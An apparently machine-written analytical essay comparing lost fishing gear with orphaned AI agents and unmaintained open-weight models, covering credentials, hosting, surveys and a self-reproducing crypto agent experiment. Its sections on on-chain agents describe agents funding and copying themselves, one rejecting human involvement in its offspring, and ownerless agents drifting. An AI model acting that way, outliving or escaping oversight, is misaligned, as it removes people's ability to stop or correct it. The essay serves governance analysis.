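# Governing AI agents and open models that outlive their deployers: lessons from abandoned fishing gear

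## Lost fishing gear and the terms of the comparison

Ghost gear is fishing gear left in the water outside its owner's control, whether on purpose or by accident. Officials call it abandoned, lost or otherwise discarded fishing gear, usually shortened to ALDFG. Some of it is only litter, but some keeps catching and killing animals when no one tends it any more, which is called ghost fishing. The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) warned in *Our oceans are haunted* (2021) that such gear kills whatever it catches.

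Fisheries authorities have worked on the problem of lost gear for decades. They have asked fishers to mark their gear, report losses, fit traps with parts that rot and bring old nets ashore. Some charge producers for disposal, and some pay crews to retrieve lost gear.

A similar problem has begun to appear with artificial intelligence. A company can start a program that buys, posts or trades on its behalf, then go bankrupt, lose the one employee who looked after the program, or forget about it. A laboratory can release a model for anyone to download, then stop fixing it while people still use it. Whether the fishing measures can help with AI depends on how closely the two problems match, which depends on what nets and traps do after their owners lose them.

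### How lost gear goes on catching

Whether lost gear can ghost fish depends mostly on whether it needs a vessel or crew to catch fish in normal use. A vessel has to tow a trawl, and a crew has to draw a purse seine closed around a shoal. Gilman, Musyl and colleagues (2021) point out in *Highest risk abandoned, lost and discarded fishing gear* that such nets typically stop catching once they come away from the vessel. Gillnets, pots and longlines are passive gear, which fishers set, leave to catch fish unattended, and collect later.

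A gillnet is a wall of thin netting with floats along its top edge and weights along the bottom. A fish that tries to swim through pushes its head into a mesh, which slips behind the gills and holds it. The net needs no fisher until it is hauled, so one that breaks free of its buoy and stays upright can catch fish as well as before. The dead fish draw predators and scavengers, some of which get tangled too. Gilman and colleagues call this self-baiting. It ends when the net loses its shape because currents roll it up, marine growth weighs it down and makes it visible, or a passing trawl tears through it. A net tends to lose its shape sooner on an open, flat seabed than on a reef or a wreck, where the structure shelters the netting and holds it up.

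A pot is a baited cage with a funnel-shaped entrance that is easy for a crab or lobster to get in through but hard to get out of. Once the bait is gone, the animals that die inside attract more. A pot's rigid frame keeps its shape where netting would collapse, so it can keep catching animals for a long time unless it has a panel or cord that rots and lets them out.

A longline is a main line, often kilometres long, with many short branch lines that each end in a baited hook. A lost longline soon catches much less, because bare hooks attract few animals. Animals already hooked still die and may attract scavengers, and slack line can entangle other animals. Gillnets and pots are the types of lost gear that most commonly ghost fish, according to NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency.

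Passive gear is often connected to the surface only by a rope and a float. The Norwegian Directorate of Fisheries describes in *Ghost fishing* how this connection fails. A current can drag the gear into deeper water and pull the float under, or the gear can slide down a slope. Ropes wear through, knots come loose, and passing ships can damage both. In all these cases the link to the owner fails, but the part that catches fish may be undamaged.

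### Abandoned, lost and discarded

The official name joins things with different causes, and a measure that deals with one of them may do nothing for the rest.

Gear is lost when a fisher accidentally loses control of it and cannot find or retrieve it. Causes include storms, snags on rocks and wrecks, and crowding, as when a trawler tows across a set of gillnets or a drifting longline. Depleted stocks make losses more likely because crews then fish harder, in poorer conditions and closer to one another. Gilman and colleagues list practical remedies: detailed seabed maps that let trawlers avoid snags, separate areas or seasons for towed and fixed gear, and electronic trackers on unattended gear.

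Abandoned gear is gear that the fisher could retrieve but leaves behind. An emergency may force a crew to do this. A crew fishing illegally in a closed area also has good reason to leave its nets when a patrol boat approaches, because hauling them in would bring the evidence aboard. Better buoys don't prevent this. Patrols and penalties might, although heavier penalties for illegal nets also give crews more reason to abandon them.

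Discarded gear is gear that a fisher throws overboard to get rid of it. Fishers usually do this because a worn-out net is bulky and the port may charge to take it or have nowhere to put it, while dumping it at sea is free. Free or prepaid disposal ashore removes this motive.

Someone who finds a net on the seabed can rarely tell which of these happened. Many records count only accidental loss and so, Gilman and colleagues note, may substantially understate the total. The word "lost" is also ambiguous, because gear that its owner has lost may be under someone else's control. Many tuna crews fish around drifting rafts called fish aggregating devices, or FADs, which they track by satellite buoy. Crews that come across someone else's raft routinely replace the buoy with their own, so the previous owner loses a raft that is still in use.

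### How much gear fishers lose

*Global estimates of fishing gear lost to the ocean each year* (Richardson, Hardesty and colleagues, 2022) is based on interviews in 2019 with 451 fishers in Belize, Iceland, Indonesia, Morocco, New Zealand, Peru and the United States. The interviewers mostly went to ports and spoke for five to fifteen minutes with whoever was there and willing, asking how much gear they used and how much they lost. The researchers divided the reported losses by each vessel's fishing effort, measured by engine power and days at sea, then multiplied the result by an estimate of the world's total fishing effort for 2015. The average loss across all gear was 1.82%, which is the source of the widely quoted "nearly 2% a year".

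| Gear | Share lost | Lost worldwide each year | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillnets | 0.81% | 2,963 km² | 1,153 to 4,773 km² |
| Purse seine nets | 1.51% | 75,049 km² | 49,116 to 100,981 km² |
| Trawl nets | 3.57% | 218 km² | 32 to 478 km² |
| Longline main lines | 3.33% | 739,583 km | 128,549 to 1,350,616 km |
| Longline hooks | 2.86% | 14.0 billion | 9.9 to 18.1 billion |
| Pots and traps | 0.74% | 25.4 million | 16.2 to 34.6 million |

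Purse seines make up 96% of the lost netting by area, largely because the nets are so big. The average purse seine in the survey measured 49,889 square metres, compared with 728 for the average gillnet. Crews seldom lose a whole purse seine. When they lose netting, they lose 19% of the net on average.

The people interviewed gave these figures from memory and had some reason to keep them low, as Richardson and colleagues acknowledge. The sample is small, with about 15 interviews for each type of gear in each country. It covers mostly commercial fishing, with serious gaps for small-scale, recreational and illegal fishing, and excludes fish aggregating devices and fish farms.

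The headline rate of "nearly 2%" is also safer to read as a loss per trip than as an annual loss. The share of a fisher's gear lost in a year could be several times higher. The researchers divided the items lost per trip by the items used per trip, then treated the result as an annual rate as well, on the ground that a proportion has no units. That holds only if the gear is counted afresh on every trip. A boat that sets the same 100 pots on 50 trips a year, replaces missing ones, and loses 0.74% each trip will lose about 37 pots a year, more than a third of what it owns. The survey's totals also suggest that the rate is not annual. Vessels lost 232 pots a year on average, and if that were 0.74% of the pots on board, the average vessel would carry more than 31,000. This is a rough check because the averages cover boats of very different sizes, but the discrepancy is far too large to be a rounding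 error.

This may partly explain why an earlier study by members of the same team produced such different results. *Estimates of fishing gear loss rates at a global scale* (Richardson, Hardesty and Wilcox, 2019) pooled 68 publications from 1975 to 2017 and estimated that fishers lose 5.7% of all nets, 8.6% of all traps and 29% of all lines each year. Richardson repeats these figures in the doctoral thesis *Lost fishing gear at a global scale*. The two studies give similar numbers of pots lost per vessel, 260 in the earlier one and 232 in the later, but their figures for the share of pots lost differ more than tenfold, which suggests that they calculated the shares from different totals.

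Richardson and colleagues offer other reasons for the drop. Gear, navigation and weather forecasts have improved since the 1970s, and some fisheries now mark and track gear. The older literature also includes estimates by scientists, agencies and campaign groups, who have less reason than fishers to fear reporting a high number. The 2019 figure for lines also covers a different mix of gear, combining handlines, pole-lines and trolling lines with longlines, and is based on only 92 records in total.

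The 2019 averages are stated more precisely than the evidence supports. The underlying studies reported annual losses from 0% to 79.8% for nets and from 0% to 88% for traps, and an average over such a wide range describes few real fisheries. Gilman and colleagues also criticise the statistical model because it assumed one true loss rate behind all the studies (a fixed-effects model) when it should have let the rate vary between studies, and because it handled reports of zero loss badly. The source studies come mainly from the northern hemisphere, and most are old.

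The 2022 estimate is still used because there is no better one. The Research Institute for Sustainability's *Coordination Gaps Slow Progress on Baltic Sea 'Ghost Gear'* (2026) quotes its figure of "almost two per cent". The Global Ghost Gear Initiative's *State of ALDFG Research (2025)* lists five papers on quantities for that year, all of them regional.

Popular versions of the numbers need even more care. In a summary for CSIRO, the Australian research agency, Hardesty, Wilcox and colleagues (2022) wrote that at current rates 65 years of lost nets would cover the entire planet. Their own totals give about 78,000 square kilometres of netting a year, or 5.1 million over 65 years, which is 1% of the Earth's surface. The figure of 640,000 tonnes a year, which many campaigns repeat, has even weaker support. Gilman and colleagues trace it to a 2009 United Nations report that assumed gear made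 up less than a tenth of a 1975 guess at all marine litter. Kuczenski et al., in *Plastic gear loss estimates from remote observation*, call its origin spurious. They instead modelled industrial fishing from satellite data and, according to Faunalytics' *Plastic Gear Loss From Industrial Fishing*, produced a median estimate of 48,400 tonnes for 2018, excluding small-scale fisheries and deliberately dumped gear.

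### Which gear does most harm

Quantity is a poor guide to damage. Purse seines dominate the lost area, but most of that netting no longer catches anything. Gilman and colleagues tried to rank 18 kinds of gear by total harm, using the formula

RR = R × E + 2 × O

where R is the rate at which a fishery produces derelict gear, E stands in for how much of that gear is in use (the average of its catch and the area it covers), and O is the harm from one unit of derelict gear. They scaled each input so that the worst gear scores 1. O is itself the average of six scores, for ghost fishing, microplastics and toxins, the spread of invasive species, damage to habitats, obstruction of ships and other gear, and the spoiling of coasts.

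Set gillnets and drift gillnets ranked worst. Tuna purse seines came next because of the fish aggregating devices (FADs) used with them, followed by bottom trawls and pole-and-line fishing around anchored FADs, then traps of various kinds. Bottom longlines and ordinary purse seines were near the end of the list.

The doubled O largely determines the scores. For set gillnets, the published scores give R × E a value of about 0.11 and 2 × O a value of 1.9, so the amount of lost gear contributes some 5% of the total. The researchers chose this weighting so that a harmful gear would not rank low merely because its losses were poorly counted. It makes the result close to a ranking of harm per lost item. But it only partly protects the ranking from weak inputs. Pots have one of the highest loss rates in the table and bottom trawls a low one, while the 2022 interviews found nearly the reverse. If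 bottom trawls had the pots' loss rate, their score would rise from about 1.66 to 2.10 and overtake both kinds of gillnet, which score about 2.01.

As with lost fishing gear, a count of forgotten AI programs would be a poor measure of damage if most of them do nothing and a few can spend money.

### The ban and its accident exception

International law already forbids throwing fishing gear into the sea. Annex V of MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, deals with garbage and has been in force since the end of 1988. It bans the discharge of all plastics, including synthetic ropes and synthetic fishing nets. But a ship does not break the rule if it loses gear by accident and the crew took all reasonable precautions, or if the crew lets gear go to protect the marine environment, the ship or themselves.

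The exception is hard to object to, because fishers do not want to lose nets they have paid for, and a rule that punished crews for every snag would mostly punish bad luck. But it makes the ban difficult to enforce. A dumped net and a lost net look alike on the seabed, and nobody can judge whether a crew took reasonable precautions without knowing which crew it was and what happened that day. The ban therefore depends on gear marks and loss reports. Even when everyone tells the truth, the ban leaves a gap, because it does not require anyone to retrieve a gillnet that a careful skipper loses in a storm, though the net may go on killing fish.

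Campaigners want more than this. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Plastic fishing and aquaculture gear in the Global Plastics Treaty* (2025) calls for binding duties on states to prevent and remedy gear pollution over the gear's whole life.

A similar rule for AI would depend on what counts as a reasonable precaution. A spending limit, an expiry date on a password and a second person who knows how to switch the system off are obvious candidates, and each costs less than a tracker on a net.

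### Agents, models and the people behind them

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions through tools, accounts or payments. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives phone calls and online purchases as examples. A language model by itself only turns one text into another. The program around it describes the situation to the model, takes the model's answer as the next step, carries out that step in a browser or a mailbox, and gives the model the result. It can repeat this for as long as the computer runs and the accounts stay open.

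An agent's deployer is the person or organisation that starts it and is responsible for it. The developer trained the model, and either released it or offers it as a service. A host supplies the computing, model access, storage or accounts that the agent depends on. One company may fill all three roles, while a small business that runs an agent may be only the deployer. A credential is a key, token or password that lets the agent use an account or service.

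An orphaned agent is one that can still act although no one maintains or supervises it. The security industry already has a similar term to fishing's "ghost gear". Mike Engle, a co-founder of the identity company 1Kosmos, writes about "ghost agents", though he doesn't compare them to fishing gear. In his hypothetical example, a procurement employee's ordering agent buys 500 laptops three months after she leaves. The firm had closed her account, but the agent had its own credentials. An on-chain agent holds its own cryptocurrency wallet and has its identity or operation on a blockchain, so it can pay its bills without going through the deployer.

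An open-weight model is one whose weights (the numbers adjusted during training) anyone can download, copy and run. It is unmaintained when people still use it but its developer no longer fixes it, supports it or answers for it. Developers cannot recall such a model. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* warns that no one can contain open weights after release, and that others can retrain them to bypass the built-in safeguards.

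An orphaned agent can do damage while nobody is present, but a stored model file does nothing until a person or an agent runs it. The file is closer to a net in a shed than to a net in the water, except that anyone can enter the shed and take a perfect copy. If the model is unmaintained, its developer no longer repairs it, but it still does damage only when it is in use. So a measure that stops unattended systems may help a good deal with agents but hardly at all with model files.

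### What the comparison rests on

An orphaned agent resembles a lost gillnet in that it works unattended, other people bear the consequences, and its owner may be hard to find. The comparison holds well on the first point because losing the link to the owner doesn't damage the part that acts, just as a net can still catch fish after its float has sunk.

The comparison is looser on costs. A skipper who loses a pot pays for the pot but not for the lobsters it kills. A deployer who forgets an agent also avoids paying for most of the harm to others, but somebody has to keep paying for the agent's computing, and the monthly bill is a reminder that the skipper never gets. Fishers dump old nets at sea because bringing them ashore costs money. Switching an agent off saves money, so deliberate dumping should be rare among agents, and forgetting and bankruptcy more common. A developer who stops supporting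 an open-weight model is more like the fisher with a worn-out net, because the careful option is more expensive.

The owner of an abandoned AI agent or model may be easier or harder to find than the owner of lost fishing gear. A hosting company usually knows whose payment card it charges, but an on-chain agent may have no card on file, and developers have no list of who holds copies of a downloaded model.

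The comparison fails in some respects. A lost net can fish without further support, but an agent needs computing, a model and live credentials every day. Whoever supplies these can stop, which gives hosts a power over orphaned agents that nobody has over nets. Copying, however, makes models harder to remove than nets, because a host that deletes one copy leaves the others in place. A net also only becomes less effective over time, whereas an agent may meet new situations or run on a newer model than the one its deployer tested.

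Nobody seems to have compared AI with lost fishing gear in print before, but there are other published analogies for abandoned AI. The closest is a legal one, in Stone and Stone's *Python Hunting*, which compares "Abandoned AI" with the Burmese pythons that pet owners released into the Florida Everglades. Stone and Stone are concerned with physical machines, such as a driverless taxi that keeps earning fares to pay for its own power after its last owner has gone. They argue that, as with the snakes, there may be nobody to sue, so the law should collect money for removal in advance. A footnote likens such machines to space junk. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) uses feral animals as an image for on-chain agents whose owners have died or lost their keys. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) is instead about the habits, tainted records and unsettled blame that remain in an institution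 after it has switched a system off.

Pythons and feral cats breed and adapt, so they are a good comparison for an agent that can pay for its own operation, move between computers and change its own behaviour. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines a self-sovereign agent in roughly this way. A lost net is a better comparison for a purchasing program that somebody left running, because it doesn't breed or adapt. Fishing gear also has a longer record of practical measures that people have tried on ordinary, careless owners.

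### How an abandoned stock builds up

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how loss, decay and retrieval work together, for either pots or agents.

Suppose that N items are in use and that owners replace whatever they lose, so that N stays the same. Each year a share L of them goes astray, which adds LN items to the abandoned stock. Of the items already in that stock, a share d stops working each year without help, and people retrieve a share r, meaning that they find the items and remove or disable them. If the stock is S, it changes over the year by

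LN − (d + r)S

and it stops changing when additions and removals balance, at

S = LN / (d + r).

With N = 10,000, L = 2%, d = 0.2 and r = 0, owners lose 200 items a year. The stock settles at 1,000 because 200 items also fail each year at that level. Starting from zero, it reaches 672 after five years and 893 after ten.

That stock would fall to 500 if owners halved their losses, if makers built the items to fail twice as fast, or if crews retrieved a fifth of the stock every year. Retrieval would mean hauling 100 items annually for as long as the fishery lasts. If the items were more durable and only 2% of abandoned ones failed each year, the stock would climb to 10,000, as many as are in use.

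For gear, d measures how soon the catching stops, which may be long before the plastic is gone. For an agent, it depends on how soon credentials expire, payments fail or model versions are retired. Deployers have not been surveyed the way fishers have, so L and d for agents are guesses. The formula does not fit open-weight models, because copying can add to the stock even when nothing is lost.

It also assumes that N is constant, which is far from true of agents. If N grows by a share g each year, the ratio of abandoned items to items in use settles at L / (d + r + g). With agents doubling every year (g = 1) and the other values as before, that ratio is 1.7%, compared with 10% with no growth. Orphaned agents would therefore look rare while this growth continued. Once it stopped, the ratio would rise about sixfold, even if deployers were no more careless than before.

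## How AI agents and released models go on without their deployers

Unlike a lost fishing pot, an agent needs a trigger to start it, valid credentials, computing that somebody pays for, access to a model, and usually some memory of what it has already done. If any of the first four fails, the agent stops, so how long an orphaned agent lasts depends largely on whose name each of them is in.

### What an agent needs to keep running

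A language model does nothing until something sends it text, so every agent needs a trigger. This can be a clock that starts the agent every Monday, the arrival of an email, or a webhook, which is a web address that starts the agent when another program sends a message to it. A schedule on a server keeps starting the agent after its author has resigned, died or lost access, until the server shuts down. A webhook can go unused for years and still start the agent when a message arrives.

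Whether an agent keeps its access after its deployer is gone depends partly on its credentials. With a delegated login, usually through a standard called OAuth, a person signs in once and the service issues the agent a short-lived token. The agent has to keep renewing the token, and can't once that person's account is closed. A static key is a string of characters that works until someone cancels it. When a deployer leaves a firm, the delegated login fails soon after the IT department closes the account, but the static key still works. The deployer's death alone disables neither, because the service has no record of it until someone reports it. If a deployer loses the keys, the agent keeps running with its own copy, but the deployer may no longer be able to log in and stop it.

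Static keys are common among the servers that connect AI agents to tools. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that use a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Of these, 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. These percentages count every server equally, though a few popular ones may account for most of the use. Anyone who finds such a key can use it. The paper also cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for such servers on the public parts of the code-sharing site GitHub, of which 2,117 were valid.

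*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, found that the literature mostly treats credentials as a setting and has almost nothing on expiring a token when the authority behind it ends. Revoking an agent's access is also harder than closing a departing employee's account, because an agent may go through several events in a month that should each lead someone to revoke its access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists such events, including the end of the agent's task, a change of model or instructions, a leaked key and tampering with its memory.

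An agent's program often runs on a rented server and sends requests to a model whose developer charges by use. If the deployer goes bankrupt and stops paying its bills, the host eventually suspends the account and the agent stops, even if its credentials are still valid. This may take a while, because an administrator who keeps an insolvent business trading may also keep paying its hosting bills after the staff who understood the agent have left. When a deployer who is a private person dies, the bills can still be charged to their card until the bank learns of the death.

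Agents can also lose model access when developers retire old models. An agent set to call a specific version gets an error once that version is retired, while one set to call the newest version keeps running on a model its deployer never tried it with. An agent that runs an open-weight model on its own machine has no model access fees, and the developer can't cut it off by retiring the model.

Of all the supports an agent can lose, memory is the least likely to stop it, though the loss can change what the agent does. An agent that has lost its records may repeat work, and one with old records may act on prices or names that nobody has corrected. *Always-On Agents* describes how an agent restored from a saved copy may repeat an interrupted request in slightly different words, so that the receiving service treats it as new and, if the request was a payment, the agent pays twice.

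### Agents inside companies

Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed 10 practitioners and surveyed 370 executives for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. They report that company agents usually run in the "user context" of whoever built them, with all of that person's permissions. This is poor security, since an employee without access to patient records can get them by asking the agent of a colleague who has access. But it has the accidental benefit that the agent loses its access when its builder leaves and IT closes the account.

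So in companies the credential often fails first, if the agent borrowed it from its owner and the owner has left. Microsoft also counts an agent as orphaned when its owner changes roles. In that case nobody closes the account, so the login still works, and the agent keeps running with the permissions of someone who now does another job and may have stopped thinking about the agent. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of case, in which agents carry out an instruction long after its author has moved on.

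*Agent Authenticator* counts it as a failure when a service cannot tell an agent's actions from its user's. The natural remedy is to give the agent its own identity. This improves security but removes an accidental benefit, because the agent no longer stops when an employee leaves. The change is under way. More than half of the organisations in one survey said that their agents use such "workload identities", according to Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026). If a firm makes the change without also recording who is responsible for each agent, its access logs will be clearer but its orphaned agents will run for longer.

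### What the surveys count

Most of the figures on neglected company agents come from firms that sell ways of finding and controlling such agents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, reports that one of these firms, Arrakis Security, analysed agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit industry body, ran an online survey in January 2026. The vendor Token Security paid for the survey and helped write the questions. *Who owns AI agent access?* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes another survey that the Alliance ran that month for the vendor Aembit.

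| Sponsor | Sample | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Arrakis Security | Thousands of agents in customers' live systems | 76% of enabled agents had not run for 60 days, 44% had not run for 180 days, 19% used keys that never expire |
| Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | 82% had discovered unknown agents in the past year, 41% more than once, 21% had a formal process for decommissioning |
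| Aembit | 228 IT and security professionals | 67% used agents to automate tasks, 15% had no agents in production |

The Arrakis figures are the most useful because they come from records of what agents did. The 180-day figure is more reliable than the 60-day one, since an agent that only prepares a quarterly report can be inactive for more than 60 days and still be in use. But the figures cover customers of a company that sells agent security, who may have more agents than most firms or manage them less well.

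Dormant agents also differ from orphaned ones. A dormant agent may still have an owner, who needs it only for the annual audit. An orphaned agent that runs every night counts as active, so a search for dormant agents misses the ones most like a lost net that is still fishing. The agents it finds are more like nets in storage, but outsiders can start some of them. Anyone with the right web address could start about a quarter of the dormant agents, because their webhooks did not check who had sent the message. If "dormant" here means idle for 60 days, that is about 19% of all the enabled agents. An agent started this way still has whatever access its stored credentials give. Tal Baron, the chief executive of Arrakis, explained why agents accumulate by saying that "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it".

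The Alliance's press release says that 82% of organisations have unknown agents running in their systems, but respondents reported discovering such agents during the past year. Once discovered, an agent is no longer unknown, and whoever built it may still look after it. The figure shows that companies keep poor lists of their agents, but it is weaker evidence of orphaned agents than it looks. The finding that 21% have a formal decommissioning process is more relevant, because at the other firms shutting down an agent depends on someone remembering it.

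Surveys of this kind also give different figures. In Token Security's survey, 65% of respondents reported an incident involving an agent in the past year, while another Cloud Security Alliance report, for the vendor Zenity, found that nearly half of organisations had experienced such a security incident. The two may have defined an incident differently. *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a figure from the vendor Reco that covers AI tools in general, including ones that do nothing until an employee types into them. None of these figures is a count of orphaned agents.

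### A purchasing agent whose owner has left

The following case is invented, but it follows real rules. A buyer at a pump manufacturer sets up an ordering agent in Power Automate, Microsoft's service for automating office work. Microsoft calls each automation a flow. Every Monday at six, the buyer's flow reads the stock levels from a shared spreadsheet, uses a language model to decide what to order, places the order with a supplier and files the confirmation. A typical order is for $4,000 of rubber seals. One Friday the buyer leaves the firm, and that evening IT closes her account.

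Suppose first that the flow opened the spreadsheet and the supplier's site through her logins. Microsoft's *Manage orphaned flows when the owner leaves the organization* warns that flows can fail when they depend on a departed user's account. On Monday the flow starts on schedule but can't open the spreadsheet. The firm may run short of seals, but it makes no unwanted purchases.

If the connections survive, the licence fails next. A scheduled flow runs under its owner's licence, according to Microsoft's *Power Automate licensing FAQ*. When the owner of a premium flow (one that uses the connections Microsoft charges extra for) has left, Microsoft slows the flow down, notifies its owners, and turns it off after 14 days if nobody acts. That leaves time for two Monday orders, worth $8,000. The warning may do little good, because the buyer was the only owner and nobody reads her mail any more.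 An older Microsoft page gives a much slower timetable, in which suspension might not come until 180 days after a notice to administrators. Counting from the day she left, that would allow 26 orders, worth $104,000.

Now suppose that the firm had set the agent up properly. It bought a Process licence, which Microsoft recommends for essential business processes. The licence belongs to the flow, so the flow keeps running whoever leaves. The firm also connected the flow to the supplier with a company key that never expires. On the Monday after the buyer leaves, the agent orders seals as before. It still has its trigger, credentials, computing and model, but the person who monitored it has gone.

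This does no harm at first because the firm needs seals. Three months later it drops the pump that used them. The buyer would have changed the agent's instructions, but nobody else knows they exist. The warehouse staff stop updating that row of the spreadsheet because they no longer use the part, so it still shows the last low number, and every Monday the model recommends another order based on that number. Accounts pays each invoice because each one matches an order. After twelve weeks, when the firm has spent $48,000, someone in the warehouse asks who keeps buying seals.

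The agent is also hard to spot on the company's software bill. Microsoft lists the Process licence at $150 a month, a charge few people would notice, and the person who would have recognised it has left.

To end the orders, an administrator with the right privileges can search the firm's flows for one with no listed owner, then assign it a new one. The search is now easier for agents built in Microsoft's Copilot products. Microsoft's *Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls* (2025) announced a dashboard card that lists agents whose creators have left. An administrator can block, delete or reassign such an agent in Microsoft's admin centre, and can also transfer ownerless agents to managers in bulk, according to Microsoft's *Admins can manage agents at scale with bulk lifecycle actions*. None of this happens until an administrator decides to do it. A bulk transfer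 also records a new owner without telling them what the agent does, and a manager who receives ten agents in one afternoon may look after none of them.

Deleting the flow isn't quite the end either, because the supplier's key still works until someone cancels it.

Everything the firm did to make the agent reliable also made it last longer after it was abandoned, much as a wreck holds up a lost gillnet. A careless version would have stopped sooner, like a net that collapses when it comes loose. The firm could have kept the agent reliable and still made sure it would stop if abandoned by making the company key expire unless a named person renewed it.

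### Agents on a private person's machine

The best-known personal agent is OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs in the background on its user's own device and takes instructions through messaging apps. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that more than 360,000 people had starred it on GitHub by May 2026, five months after its first code appeared. To act for its user, such an agent needs keys to a paid model, logins for the user's accounts, access to local files, and add-on programs from third parties. People use such agents to run smart-home devices and trade shares.

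If the user dies or loses interest, the agent's machine may be the first thing to fail. An agent on a laptop stops when somebody closes the lid. On a small computer that is always on, the agent keeps running until the family unplugs it, the prepaid model credit runs out or the bank blocks the card. Most agents abandoned this way should last weeks or months. An agent that runs an open-weight model on the same computer could last much longer, since it needs only electricity and an internet connection. A household may keep paying for both without knowing what the computer does.

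*ASTELD* (2026) cites checks from late March 2026 that found about 500,000 copies of OpenClaw reachable from the internet, some because their users had put them on rented servers and others because of configuration mistakes. Attackers could take over more than 15,000 of them directly, through known flaws. The checks measured exposure, so we can infer little from them about how many copies had been abandoned. But an abandoned copy gets no security updates unless it installs them by itself, so it becomes easier to take over as people discover new flaws. An agent that an intruder has taken over is like the drifting raft whose buoy another tuna crew has swapped for its own. Someone controls it again, but its accounts are still in the original owner's name, which now identifies the wrong person.

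### Agents on a blockchain

An on-chain agent's credentials may last the longest. Some of these agents run inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The agent's program generates its keys there, and nobody outside can copy or cancel them. Hu and Fangting point out that a dead owner's wallet looks the same on the blockchain as an inactive owner's. An owner can also disappear by losing the seed phrase (the list of words that restores a wallet) or, where a group owns the agent and decides by online vote, because the members stop voting. None of these events affects the agent's own keys.

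The money runs out first. When the wallet cannot pay for the next transaction, the agent freezes. Hu and Fangting call this bankruptcy and distinguish it from death because, they say, anyone can send the wallet money and restart the agent, even decades later.

Most dormant agents probably become harder to revive over time. A blockchain keeps an agent's wallet, and any contracts written to the chain, for as long as people run it. But the agent's model, memory and sealed keys usually sit on somebody's computers, and a host that has gone unpaid for years has no obvious reason to keep them. Revival after a month seems plausible, but revival after thirty years would need a host that kept the files, hardware that can still open them, and a model that someone still runs.

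Hu and Fangting call an agent "feral" when it has lost its owner but kept its abilities. It behaves as before at first, then drifts, because nobody corrects it as its model changes, its memory fills up and the market rewards whatever behavior pays its bills. They compare it to free-ranging cats, which kill over a billion birds a year in the United States because they are good at hunting, not because anything is wrong with them. Similarly, a feral trading agent would do harm by being good at making money with nobody limiting its methods.

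Spore.fun is the closest thing to a field test of this. Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala Network, which sells sealed computing, launched it in December 2024. Each agent issues its own meme coin, a cryptocurrency token that people buy mainly as a gamble, and pays for its computing from the proceeds. If the coin's total market value reaches $500,000, the agent launches a child agent with slightly altered settings. If the coin doesn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent shuts itself down. For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) collected 17,214 posts by the original agent on the social network X, traced the agents' transactions, and held two interviews with the developers.

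The agents covered their own costs and reproduced. The second generation had two agents, the third six, the fourth four and the fifth one. By 18 May 2025, less than five months after the launch, all thirteen descendants were gone and only the original agent was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet. If its computing cost $1,000 a month (an invented figure), that money would last more than nine years without further income.

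The thirteen failures don't show how long such agents last when left alone, since the rules told unsuccessful ones to shut down. The developers also intervened. Trading bots bought up the children's coins the moment a parent issued them, which left the new agents without funds, and the developers twice rewrote the launch procedure to protect them. They also kept a kill switch. X could throttle or suspend the agents' accounts, and it required a verified phone number for accounts that used its programming interface. Spore.fun therefore shows that an agent can earn enough to support itself while its developers watch over it and a company controls its main way of reaching buyers. That is far short of Hu and Fangting's agent, which has no owner and which nobody can stop.

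The evidence for drift is somewhat better. Two of the agents, Adam and Eve, began with identical code. After about two weeks of different conversations, Adam posted that it wanted no human involvement in the design of its offspring, while Eve welcomed such involvement. Hu and Rong attribute this to the agents' different memories and to chance in the model's output, and they rule out any real intention. Users also found that they could make an agent repeat an insult by sending it the same phrase many times. An agent's output can therefore change quickly without anyone changing its code. Nothing in Spore.fun tests the separate claim that an ownerless agent would drift towards fraud because fraud is profitable.

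Hu and Fangting describe the rest of their paper as design fiction. They invented an inheritance protocol dated 2035 and looked for ways to defeat it, with language models playing both sides. The forged death certificates, the registry of the dead and the agent that poses as its own human heir all come from that exercise. None of this has happened, but the scenarios are useful warnings to anyone drafting such a rule.

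An on-chain agent with money in its wallet and no owner would be the clearest parallel to a lost net that is still catching fish, and a well-funded one could keep running for years. When the money runs out, the agent is more like a net that has collapsed on the seabed, except that a stranger could restart it by paying for a few transactions.

### Models whose developers have moved on

An open-weight model needs none of these supports from its developer, whose resignation, death or bankruptcy doesn't affect the copies that other people hold.

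People also keep using a released model in ways that hide where it came from. Some fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own examples to do one job better, and publish the result under a new name. Others compress that version to run on cheaper machines, or fine-tune it again. A company may then build a customer-service product on a model three or four steps removed from the original. Its customers see only the product's name, and the company may not know which original model the product is based on. Yet most of each version's behavior still comes from the original training, and it may have inherited the original's faults.

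In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Programs that fetched the file from that address failed, but people who had saved a copy could still use it. Some of them uploaded their copies to a new address, so repairing a broken program often meant changing one line of code.

When a developer moves on from a model, it stops releasing fixes, passing on warnings and answering questions. Fixes were already of limited use, because correcting a model means releasing a new file, and people who have the old one must notice and replace it themselves. The loss of warnings matters more. If researchers find that a model writes insecure code in some common situation, or that a certain phrase switches off its safeguards, they have no developer to tell, and the people who use the model may never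 hear about it. A hospital that wants to know what data the model learned from, or whether its licence allows a particular use, can no longer find out.

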